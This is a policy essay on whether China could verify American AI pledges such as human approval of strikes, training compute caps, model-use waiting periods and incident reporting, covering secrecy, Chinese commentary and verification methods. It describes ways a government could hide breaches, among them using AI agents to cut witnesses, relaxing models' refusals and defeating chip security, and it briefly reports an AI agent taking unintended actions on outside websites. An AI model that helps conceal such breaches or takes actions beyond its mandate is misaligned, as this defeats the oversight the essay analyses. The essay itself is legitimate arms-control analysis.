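China could check American incident reports against the incidents it found itself. If its analysts found 20 incidents and Washington had reported 15 of them, they could estimate that Washington was reporting about three-quarters of the incidents they could find. This method would miss incidents inside secret networks, but a single confirmed omission could prove a breach if the pledge clearly defined a serious incident.

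Nobody has agreed on such a definition yet, and it would be the obvious place to look for an excuse. California officials placed the Hugging Face break-in below their state's mandatory reporting threshold. An American official could likewise say an incident was too minor to report, call it an ordinary cyberattack, or say the 72 hours would begin when the investigation ended. The federal government might also not know about an incident, because California's law requires companies to report to a state office. Amodei wants federal law to make companies disclose serious incidents publicly, which would help both Washington and Beijing.

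### Fewer people to keep the secret

Automation could make some of these breaches much easier to hide because fewer people would be involved. At the higher of Grimes's two leak rates, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 500 to 50 lowers the five-year chance of exposure from 44% to about 6%. A company that once needed hundreds of engineers for a secret project might soon need only a few dozen people to direct AI agents.

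Scher argues that automation could make forbidden research either harder or easier to detect. AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer moral and legal objections. That would help China only if the United States let inspectors in. Without that access, automation would mostly make violations easier to hide.

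Using AI agents creates some new risks for a government breaking a pledge in secret. Agents leave detailed logs, which a hacker could copy in minutes. They sometimes take unintended actions on outside websites, as Claude did in 2026. They may also refuse a task, though the government can ask a supplier to relax those refusals. Running many agents takes a lot of computing power, so a secret project as big as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would compete with paying customers for chips.

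Letting software launch a strike without an officer's approval would break a pledge to require that approval. It would also remove a potential witness, since there would be no approving officer who could later tell Congress or a reporter about the strike.

### Breaches that a president might not know about

Officials can break a promise that a president made in good faith, as CIA officials did when they kept shellfish toxin. A military command could give its software more freedom than Washington had approved, especially during a war, and call the change a technical update. A developer might break a waiting period because its managers suspected that a competitor had.

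Whether the United States had broken its promise would depend on the wording. If it had promised that no American company would use a new model early, a single company could break the promise by doing so. If it had promised only to forbid early use, the government could say it had kept the promise as long as it enforced the rule. Enforcement would require powers that Amodei is still asking Congress to create, including the power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

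China might not be able to tell whether the president had ordered a breach or it had been carried out without the president's knowledge, but the right response would depend on which was true. A private warning could lead a president who did not know about the breach to stop it, but a president who had ordered it would use the warning to hide it better.

Scher suggests that leaders could reduce the danger by publicly declaring that secret work is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which CIA Director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The directive was sensible, but it did not lead to the discovery of the shellfish toxin.

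### Conduct that a lawyer could defend

The United States has reinterpreted an arms agreement with a rival before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union banned the development and testing of space-based missile defenses. In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a new reading that allowed such work if the defenses used new technologies, such as lasers. After Congress and American allies objected, the administration said it would keep to the old reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

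Moscow learned of that change because an American official announced it on television, and senators then argued about it for years. An administration could reinterpret an AI pledge more quietly. The Shenzhen understanding has no published text for the Senate to defend, and the Justice Department has kept legal opinions on national security secret, including those on warrantless surveillance. A secret opinion might conclude that a commander who approves a war plan is "involved" in every attack that software later launches under it. Officials who relied on that opinion could sincerely deny that they had broken the pledge.

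This kind of breach is the hardest for a rival to prove, because even complete records would show officials following legal advice. It works less well when a pledge sets a numerical limit. Lawyers could interpret "involved" or "serious" loosely, but they would have trouble arguing that a company had complied with a cap of 10^24 FLOP if it had trained a single model with 10^26.

The table compares the four pledges. The numbers of people and the delays are rough judgments. The delays measure the time until public exposure, and Chinese intelligence might find out sooner.

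| Pledge | Who would know of a breach | Physical trace | Who might notice first | Delay before the public knows | A defense that lawyers could offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human is involved in launching every major operation | Dozens or hundreds know what the software can do; perhaps a dozen know about one strike | None that differs from an approved strike | The crew on duty, or investigators after a mistake | Days or weeks after a disaster; otherwise years or never | A commander approved the plan in advance |
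| No training run exceeds a compute cap | Hundreds know of the run; dozens know its size | A large site and its power use, which may look the same as legal work | Employees, then competitors | Months to more than a year | The extra training produced a separate model |
| No use of a new model for AI research for 60 to 90 days | A few dozen people, or thousands if the whole company takes part | None | Employees or outside evaluators | Weeks to months, usually after the wait has ended | Training had not finished, or the work was safety research |
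| Each side reports serious AI incidents within 72 hours | Dozens or hundreds know of the incident; a few officials know that nobody reported it | Any damage outside the organization | Victims and security researchers | Days to months if outsiders are affected; otherwise perhaps never | The incident was not serious enough to report |

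## How does American secrecy look from Beijing?

A Chinese analyst without access to secret intelligence has to judge American military AI from what Americans make public. In *Drawing the Line* (2026), Zhang Aoran described how little that reveals. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, published the article on June 10, six weeks after the Pentagon named its eight suppliers for classified networks.

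Zhang calls the problem a "visibility gap". A missile has a visible body, a purchase contract and a test record, but a language model can enter a military system as a plug-in or an agent that nobody bought as a weapon and still influence which targets officers attack. Outside researchers, reporters and even some members of Congress struggle to get technical details about models on classified networks. Nondisclosure clauses may stop the companies from saying whether anyone changed a model's safety filters. The public must rely on official statements, anonymous officials' remarks, fragments of congressional hearings and investigations after something has gone wrong.

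Zhang cites a talk in May in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that American forces had used the Maven system throughout the campaign in Iran, which covered 13,000 targets in 38 days. Zhang also discusses one of the deadliest events of the war, the explosion on February 28 that killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, Iran. An American official told the Associated Press anonymously that the United States was "very likely" responsible. More than three months later, Zhang could not tell from public evidence whether Maven or any other software had played a part, and so declines to blame AI.

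Zhang wants the Pentagon to keep five kinds of records for its riskiest uses of AI: the model's version and safety settings, the sources and dates of its data, its answers and their confidence levels, the human reviews (including any rejections), and the commander's authorization with the legal advice behind it. These records would also show whether a human had been seriously "involved" in a strike. But Zhang asks only for independent oversight "within secure limits", so foreign governments still couldn't see them.

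Zhang finds the same weaknesses in Congress and the courts that American critics do, and adds that purchasing officials are under pressure to move quickly. The article does not discuss inspectors general or congressional auditors. The Pentagon says it hired several companies to avoid depending on one. Zhang makes the more original argument that this also makes it harder for any single company to enforce its own rules, since the Pentagon can turn to another.

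Zhang then writes that other countries and international organizations have few ways to verify how a military uses a private company's model once a third company has built it into a classified network. Even the developer may not know, as Anthropic's questions about the Maduro raid suggest. Zhang does not accuse the United States of breaking a promise to China, because the article predates the Shenzhen understanding and is mainly about who is responsible for mistakes.

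### What Chinese officials say about American military AI

Chinese officials have sometimes been much harsher. On March 11, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, a reporter asked Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon had demanded that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively in Venezuela and Iran (China Daily, 2026). Jiang condemned giving algorithms the power to decide who lives or dies, and warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true. The Chinese text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* is a little stronger than the English, referring to the unrestricted "militarization" of AI and not just its "application". In TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*, Jiang also opposes using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military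 dominance".

Jiang Bin's statement hardly mentions secrecy. He objected to conduct that American newspapers had already reported, and treated the removal of limits as a known fact. The ministry complained that the United States was openly doing too much with AI.

On September 24, during the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, a reporter asked Jiang Bin a similar question about American media reports of wide military use of AI. Jiang answered with general principles, saying that humans should direct military AI and that weapons should stay under human control and within international rules, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). Jiang did not criticize the United States or mention *The Terminator*. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry said it respected Washington's choice of the term "super intelligence", according to People's Daily's *China respects U.S. choice on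 what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Little happened between March and September to reassure a worried Chinese officer. Trump replaced the Biden rules on national security AI, and the Pentagon signed up suppliers on terms of "lawful operational use". The state visit better explains the change in Beijing's tone, so its official statements are a poor guide to how much American secrecy troubles the Chinese government.

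The fullest official account of Chinese policy is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published the year before the Shenzhen summit. It calls on major countries to develop military AI prudently and accuses unnamed governments of double standards. It also complains that "a certain country" withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019, and announced both decisions publicly. Given this grievance about open withdrawals, a Chinese planner might worry less about a secret breach of the Shenzhen understanding than about a president announcing that it no longer applied.

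Chinese state media have also accused Washington of avoiding rules to keep its conduct hidden. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, but only 35 signed its declaration, and neither China nor the United States did. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes an explanation by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, who wrote that the United States wanted to stay ambiguous about autonomous weapons and avoid transparency. But Jin gave a similar reason for China's refusal, writing that China needed room to develop its own military AI. Jin added that each country fears the other would cheat on rules that are very hard to verify.

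### Why the weaker side keeps secrets

Chinese officials and state media have long argued that transparency helps strong countries and endangers weak ones. A strong country that displays its forces deters its enemies, while a weak one becomes more vulnerable, according to the state-run magazine Beijing Review (2012). In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, told a Russian newspaper that hostile American policies obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its nuclear arsenal, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. Outside China, Oliker, Staerk and colleagues also accept, in *Transparency, Ambiguity, and Prospects for New International Commitments in the Nuclear Realm*, that a weaker country gains nothing by revealing its weaknesses.

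In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu Riqiang (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces this attitude to China's early experience with nuclear weapons. He writes that Chinese leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a test ban before it had tested a bomb. By the time China signed a wider ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, so the ban preserved a large American advantage. Wu says China came to see arms control as a tool the superpowers used to restrain it, and therefore gave priority to building up its forces and keeping them secret.

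In the white paper, the government turns this experience into a rule that each country should decide how open to be about its nuclear forces according to its own security situation. It adds that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and cites its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. The paper gives no warhead count. At the summit in Spain, the Chinese delegation likewise promised "policy transparency" on military AI.

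If Beijing applied this doctrine to AI, it could ask the United States to open up first, arguing that the leading country can safely show what it has. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown University study of writings by Chinese defense experts, found that many of them worried their armed forces were behind America's in AI.

But American officials could use the same doctrine to refuse. The Pentagon published its AI strategy and the White House published most of its June memorandum, so by the white paper's standard the United States is already transparent about its intentions and policies. Zhang points to missing evidence of compliance, such as the record of who reviewed a target. The Chinese government does not offer that kind of evidence about its own nuclear forces, and it would have trouble demanding American strike logs without weakening its case for secrecy.

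China takes a different position on chemical and biological weapons. According to the white paper, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. It also wants inspections added to the treaty on biological weapons, an idea the United States rejected in 2001. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) describes a Chinese working paper that calls verification the most effective way to ensure compliance and build mutual trust.

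The difference is probably that inspectors could learn how China would fight a war from a missile base but not from a chemical plant. Beijing also gives up little by supporting biological inspections while Washington opposes them. If so, China might be more willing to admit inspectors to commercial data centers than to military networks. A limit on training would then be easier to negotiate than any check on the Shenzhen understanding.

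### Snowden, germ laboratories and altered chips

American secrets have given Chinese officials many grounds for criticizing the United States. In June 2013 President Obama was preparing to confront Xi about Chinese hacking at a summit in California when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents. Snowden, then in Hong Kong, told the South China Morning Post that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University and other Chinese targets. A Xinhua commentary called the United States "the biggest villain in our age". The white paper does not mention Snowden but makes a similar charge, condemning "large-scale, systemic and indiscriminate theft and cyberattacks around the globe".

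Seen from Beijing, the Snowden leak suggests that an American breach of an AI pledge might also come out. But it also revealed that the National Security Agency was hacking Chinese networks while American officials spent years accusing China of hacking. Washington has always said that spying for national security differs from stealing commercial secrets. A Chinese official who rejects that distinction could expect the United States to accuse China of breaking an AI pledge while secretly breaking it too.

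That suspicion is still common in Chinese commentary. In August 2026 Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, responded to former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer's article on the danger of Chinese AI. Suo (2026), in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁*, quotes Wang comparing the Americans to a thief who shouts "stop thief" and saying that reports of American forces using AI models in Iran were too numerous to count. Wang also contrasted China's open models with American "fake open source". Foreigners can test an open model's abilities, but they can't learn from it how the Chinese armed forces use their copy.

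Chinese officials have treated germ research in a similar way. In China Daily's *US criticized for clandestine bio-military activities* (2021), a Defense Ministry spokesperson said that the United States alone was blocking talks on biological inspections and had more than 200 "opaque" laboratories overseas. At the time, American officials were asking whether Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. By March 2022, the claimed number of American laboratories had grown to 336. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *US dismissal of concerns over biomilitary activities shows irresponsible attitude* (2022), said the world had "no idea" what Americans had done in those laboratories or at Fort Detrick.

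Some of these accusations are much better founded than others. The United States did reject a draft agreement on inspections, and it had hidden real biodefense projects from other members of the treaty. But the 2022 statement came while Russia was claiming that Ukraine hosted American germ weapons work. The UN's disarmament chief said the next day that the UN knew of no biological weapons programs in Ukraine. When a country is known to have kept secrets, a false accusation against it can be easier to believe, and secrecy also makes the accusation hard to disprove. The same could happen with a rumor that an American program had launched a strike by itself.

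Chinese analysts also fear that American products contain hidden functions. A Chinese government database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Since January 2026 the United States has required certain Nvidia chips to pass through American territory for testing before they go to China. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says this requirement has increased Chinese worries about tampering. One of Snowden's documents showed NSA staff opening packages of American network equipment to install surveillance devices before the customer received them. That document explains why a Chinese buyer might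 not accept an American assurance, though it does not prove that anyone has altered a chip or planted a backdoor in Claude.

### Must trust come before inspection?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Western governments often think rules and transparency gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more commonly regard trust as a precondition for cooperation. When distrust is severe, the Chinese side often thinks that formal cooperation on a sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit. Xiao adds that AI makes this worse because it is opaque and changes quickly, so each government has difficulty verifying what the other intends.

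If governments always waited for trust before agreeing to verification, they would agree to it only once they needed it less, since friendly countries can often rely on each other's word and rivals can't. But Chinese practice varies more than Xiao's account suggests. On biological weapons, China's Foreign Ministry says that verification builds trust, which is the view Xiao attributes to the West. The Chinese preference for building trust first may owe as much to the danger of revealing weaknesses as to diplomatic culture.

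Xiao recommends limited technical cooperation now, without waiting for trust, because AI accidents can spread across borders. The purpose of measures such as exchanging information about system failures would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation".

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, is more cautious about military matters. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) says that nuclear weapons and other strategic forces are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that distrust and verification problems complicate any talks. Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they already share before attempting detailed military discussions, for example by extending the 2024 promise of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems.

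Six months later Trump and Xi did something similar in Shenzhen, if Bessent's account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* is right. The advantage of agreeing on a principle first is that neither army has to reveal anything, but this kind of promise is also the easiest for either side to break secretly.

Researchers at the Tsinghua center know the American debate well from 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which draws on those talks, Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. If an American targeting program malfunctioned near Taiwan, for example, Beijing might conclude that the United States had deliberately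 removed human control. Secrecy could then hurt the United States even if it had kept its promise, because the government could not easily show the evidence that would clear it.

### One quarrel, two readings

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from public events. An analyst in Beijing could use each of the dispute's main episodes to support opposite views of the United States.

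| What became public | As a sign of openness | As a sign that limits are disappearing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms of use | Foreigners can learn what a military supplier forbade | The Pentagon fought to remove the restrictions |
| Two conflicting court rulings | A judge can overrule the defense secretary | One of the Pentagon's two designations still stands |
| The Senate hearing in May | An official revealed contract terms in public | A senator on the subcommittee had not seen the contract |
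| The agreements with eight other companies | The Pentagon named its suppliers | The Pentagon replaced a supplier that insisted on limits |

Both readings can be right, because the left-hand one is about how likely the public is to hear about a quarrel and the right-hand one is about what the Pentagon's software may do.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the Pentagon plans to let software launch strikes without an officer's approval. If she thinks such a plan would make the Pentagon twice as likely to fight Anthropic over its terms, the fight should raise her estimate to 33% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)). But Pentagon officials say the dispute is about stopping a company from vetoing the Pentagon's orders. If the Pentagon would have fought just as hard for that reason alone, her estimate should stay at 20%. Even if she followed every hearing and ruling, she would still have to guess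 the Pentagon's motives.

Chinese experts reacted differently to the dispute. In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao, who teaches at Fudan, took it as a warning. Jiang said that language models were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons, that the American push could start an arms race, and that countries needed to agree on red lines soon. Zhang's reading was mixed. The dispute showed that a company's limits might not survive inside a classified network, but Anthropic's lawsuits gave judges a chance to examine the government's decision.

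Openness can also produce confusion. After the Beijing summit in May, the Fudan center tried to work out whether the two leaders had discussed chip exports. The American trade representative said the subject was not a major topic. Trump said it "didn't come up", and then said it did. A Chinese analyst used to officials who speak more carefully might read such a contradiction as a deliberate signal, when it may mean only that nobody in Washington had coordinated the answers.

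### Is Beijing's complaint sincere?

Zhang's own references are the best reply to Chinese complaints about American secrecy. Of the 45 entries, 10 are US government pages and 20 are Western news reports, while only two are Chinese government pages. Zhang could quote a Pentagon directive, a leaked contract and a senator's doubts. An American writing a similar article about classified Chinese military networks would find no lawsuit by a Chinese AI company against the Defense Ministry and no hostile questions from legislators. The American would find some material, such as a Georgetown study, cited by Zhang, of 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. But purchasing records mainly show what an army buys and reveal little about how its officers use it.

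The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes China's insistence that transparency must always be voluntary. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, says that Beijing accepts transparency selectively and on its own terms. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a study from the Center for Global Security Research at an American weapons laboratory, reports that the lack of information about Chinese nuclear weapons has led some American officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The study considers such predictions possible but not necessarily the most likely. Chinese officials looking at American classified networks have the same incentive to assume the worst, because underestimating an enemy can do more harm than overestimating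 one.

The United States is much more open than China, but this answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers Zhang's argument. Zhang's American sources don't show what happened in particular operations, which a treaty partner would need to know. The United States can therefore be more transparent than China and still not be transparent enough to prove that it kept a promise.

Complaints about secrecy can also be useful in bargaining. They are easy to make, they put Washington on the defensive and they can support a demand for something else. The Fudan center calls chips the most "readily verifiable" test of each side's sincerity on AI. The United States had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to each of about 10 Chinese companies, but by late May none had arrived. China can count deliveries without inspecting American facilities, though the count would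 not show whether American officers supervised their software. China also wants the chips, or at least the right to buy them on better terms.

Western writers have also tried to infer what Chinese officials privately think. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that their consistent message is that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. That fits Xiao's account of trust as a precondition. A writer for CNAS (2022), another American think tank, talked with retired Chinese military leaders about AI accidents and concluded that neither side trusted the other. But retired officers who meet foreigners may not speak for those now in command, and officials who ask for better relations first may either believe this is necessary or be using it to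 delay.

### Where Chinese writers disagree

Chinese writers differ over how much restraint the United States shows. Qi Haotian of Peking University, among the most generous, says in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that Washington has "institutionalized" restraint through Directive 3000.09 and its senior reviews of some autonomous weapons. Zhang, writing the same week, doubts that the directive's call for "appropriate levels" of human judgment means much in practice, and Wang sees mainly bad faith.

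They also disagree about what China should do. Qi would like "limited two-way transparency", in which the two countries might someday share some of their methods for testing military AI to make each less likely to misjudge the other. Sun considers mutual transparency on strategic weapons difficult for now and puts principles first. Wu criticizes Chinese policy more than either. Wu argues that with a larger and safer nuclear force, China should stop viewing arms control mainly as a restraint on itself and do more to reassure other countries. In return, Wu wants the United States to limit its own strategic forces and accept that each country can destroy the other.

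Xiao also criticizes Beijing on AI. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks, but by September it had not published a clear agenda for them, which left Washington to shape most of the discussion. If Beijing believes American secrecy is a serious obstacle to an agreement, it has not yet explained publicly what it would need to see.

The more conciliatory writers, Wu, Xiao and Qi, made these arguments in English for foreign readers, while Wang's accusation appeared in Chinese on a nationalist newspaper's website. All four may have tailored their arguments to their audiences. The officers and intelligence analysts who judge American conduct for China's leaders do not publish their assessments, so Washington cannot tell whether their views are closer to Qi's or Wang's.

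## What would let China check an American promise?

Beijing has not said publicly what evidence would satisfy it, but American and British researchers have worked out what two rival governments could show each other. China can use satellites and spies without permission. Almost every stronger method requires the inspected country to let in people or equipment, so China would need American consent and would have to offer the same access in return.

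*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper from July 2025, sets out six methods for checking rules on large-scale AI. All six build on declarations, in which organizations that own or use thousands of AI chips would report in confidence which chips they have and what they run on them. The other government would then need to establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that the declaration did not omit a large cluster. A cheat would exploit whichever of these the inspectors checked worst, so all four checks would need to be strong.

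### Six ways to check a declaration

The most revealing method uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential computing could let China test an American model and see only the result, without showing the Americans the test questions. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic.

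Researchers often break such features, however. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and the RAND paper puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100 chips at about $120 billion. China would also rely on certificates from chips designed by an American company, and Chinese buyers already suspect Nvidia's products of having hidden functions.

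Two other methods attach separate devices without altering the chips. Engineers from both countries would examine these devices beforehand. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors could check whether the traffic fitted the declared job. Analog sensors would measure physical signs of activity, such as power draw, which inspectors would use to estimate the total computing the chips had done. Inspectors would also rerun random segments of the declared training on a small cluster guarded by both countries, to check whether they got nearly the same result. If the chips had done far more computing than the declared jobs needed, the company would have to explain the difference.

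Neither kind of device is ready. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that links AI chips, and measuring power precisely might take a sensor for every chip, or millions of sensors. Researchers still have to work out how to estimate computing reliably from power readings.

Even good sensors would leave a margin of error. Suppose inspectors could account for 90% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The remaining 10% equals 10,000 chips, which could exceed a training cap of 10^24 FLOP within days but would take years to exceed a cap of 10^27. Sensors of that quality could therefore enforce only a loose cap.

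The last three methods rely on people. National intelligence is the only one of the six that works without American cooperation. Staff interviews would be simple to organize. Inspectors would ask many employees the same agreed questions and look for contradictions, which are hard to avoid when a large group is lying. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 on its first Gemini models.

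A treaty could also create a whistleblower program. The United States would regularly send employees with relevant jobs to an office that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would be the same length, so managers could not tell who had reported something. An employee could read the part of her company's declaration about her own work and say whether it was true. The two governments would agree in advance on what she could reveal, so she could report a hidden training run without handing over any code. They could also offer whistleblowers cash rewards or a promise of asylum.

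Such a program would remove some of the obstacles that American whistleblowers face. Today, an engineer who told a Chinese official about an illegal training run could lose her job and might face prosecution. Under a treaty that Congress had written into law, the same conversation would be legal, and her employer would have sent her to it. She might still feel that she was helping a rival, but she would know that her own government had promised China the information.

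*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that methods relying on people would be the quickest to set up, but that nobody knows how well they would work. A government could involve only a few loyal people in a violation and train them to lie, and automation will make that easier. The paper raises the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would have to disable that behavior before cheating, and that person could become a witness.

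The table compares the six methods. The last two columns are judgments about what Washington might accept.

| Method | Is it ready? | In a company's data center | On a classified military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The features exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them | Possible if both sides come to trust the chips | Very unlikely, since one flaw could expose secret work |
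| Network taps | No | Possible after joint design and testing | Very unlikely |
| Analog sensors | Meters exist, but not reliable ways to interpret them | The easiest device to accept, since it reveals least | Unlikely, since power use could show when forces are busy |
| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | Possible for an agreed list of employees | Almost inconceivable under current secrecy rules |
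| Interviews | Could start soon | Possible with agreed questions | Almost inconceivable under current secrecy rules |
| National intelligence | Yes | Needs no consent | Needs no consent |

### What a company might accept

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assume that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods will quickly reduce the computing a powerful model needs. They also assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. They still conclude that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers after a few years of serious effort, though not today. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited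 now and still limited after five years of work.

Their main design relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. Nobody can work out the data from a string, but altered data will no longer match it. An American company would give China commitments for everything the chips in its data center processed. Later, the company would bring the data itself to a neutral data center that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, test whether the work had obeyed the rules, report the result and delete the data.

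Some existing chips can produce such commitments through confidential computing. Harack and colleagues would also accept commitments from separate network hardware. They are more optimistic about separate devices than the RAND paper is, because older factories could make the devices and both countries could watch the production. They think engineers might design, build and install some within months.

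This approach suits internal models because it tracks the work done by chips, which is the same whether or not a model is on sale. It could also make a waiting period much easier to check, because a company that gave China its commitments every day could not later deny having run a new model on day 45.

Inspectors could not feasibly test every request that employees send to a model, so Harack and colleagues suggest choosing a random sample after the company has committed itself. If 1% of the requests broke the rule, a sample of 500 would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, the chance would fall to about 39%. The test would also have to identify forbidden requests, which would be hard during a waiting period that still allowed safety research.

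Governments could start checking before the neutral data center is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, put up cameras and return to make sure nobody had moved anything. They could also restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity for a model to answer questions in text but too little for the groups to train a large model together. This would take only small changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to return to check the cables.

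Companies would probably accept interviews and outside assessors most easily, because some already let assessors study their internal models. Assessors now work on terms that the companies negotiate, but a pledge could give them a legal right to answer a few narrow questions, such as when training ended, how much computing it took and when employees first used the model. The answers would go to both governments. Beijing might doubt American assessors who depend on American companies for access. One remedy in the RAND paper is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

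### Why a military network is harder

Most of these methods measure large amounts of computing, so they would do little to help China check the Shenzhen understanding. A program that recommends targets can run on a few chips. Even if China knew exactly how much computing the Pentagon's classified networks did, it would not know whether an officer had approved a particular strike.

Inspectors could instead examine a weapon to see whether its software can physically fire it. Harack and colleagues think this is technically possible but doubt that governments would allow it, since almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also change the software after the inspection. Even if the weapon fires only on an outside signal, a human might not be in control, because another program could send the signal.

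A better idea for checking human involvement is to preserve the records of each attack. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013, in which a weapon logs how its operators used it and the military commits itself to the log without revealing it. To apply this to the Shenzhen understanding, the Pentagon could send China a string calculated from the record of who approved what in each major operation. Years later, when the details were less sensitive, a neutral panel could read the record and confirm that nobody had changed it.

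This would need no exotic technology, and officers would have a reason to take their approvals seriously if they knew outsiders might one day read the log. But a commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed, not that it was true. If an officer approved a strike after two seconds without reading anything, the approval would look the same as a careful one unless the log also recorded how long the screen was open. The panel would also learn about American operations, people and equipment, and China would have to wait years for an answer it might need within days.

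Personnel checks would face even greater resistance, because Washington would have to let officers discuss strikes with representatives of a country they might have to fight. The outside assessors who now visit AI companies could not replace these checks, since a company may not know what the military does with its model.

Secret work can also make a commercial site harder to inspect. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that one cluster may serve public products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. If American companies mixed these uses, the government might keep inspectors out of the whole building. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that they can admit inspectors later. The high-security computing centers that Trump ordered officials to plan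 in June might help with this separation, but they would also give the government large sites that no foreigner could enter.

### What a military exemption would do

Negotiators could avoid these difficulties by leaving military computing out of an agreement. Robert Trager and others took roughly this approach in a 2023 proposal to certify how well countries regulate civilian AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the proposal is not designed to withstand deliberate cheating by a major government, because of its civilian focus.

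An exemption would nullify the Shenzhen understanding, which is entirely about military decisions. Its effect on a training cap would depend on how much computing it covered. Harack and colleagues argue that if a perfect verification system covered 80% of a rival's hardware, how worried a government should be would depend on the purpose of the agreement. In a country with the equivalent of a million H100s, the other 20% could perform more than 10^27 FLOP in less than five months. A developer could train a forbidden model at an exempt site under a Pentagon contract and, unless inspectors stopped it, copy the finished model to its ordinary data centers. The United States could therefore evade a cap that China had accepted by reclassifying a data center as exempt.

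A small exemption with a fixed size would do less harm. Nuclear safeguards have a similar exemption. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors, but must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it has withdrawn. An AI agreement could exempt a set number of chips. An army with 1,000 H100s could still break a strict training cap, but it could not come close to breaking a loose one. China would still have to make sure that the Pentagon had no other chips, by tracking chips from the factory or relying on its spies.

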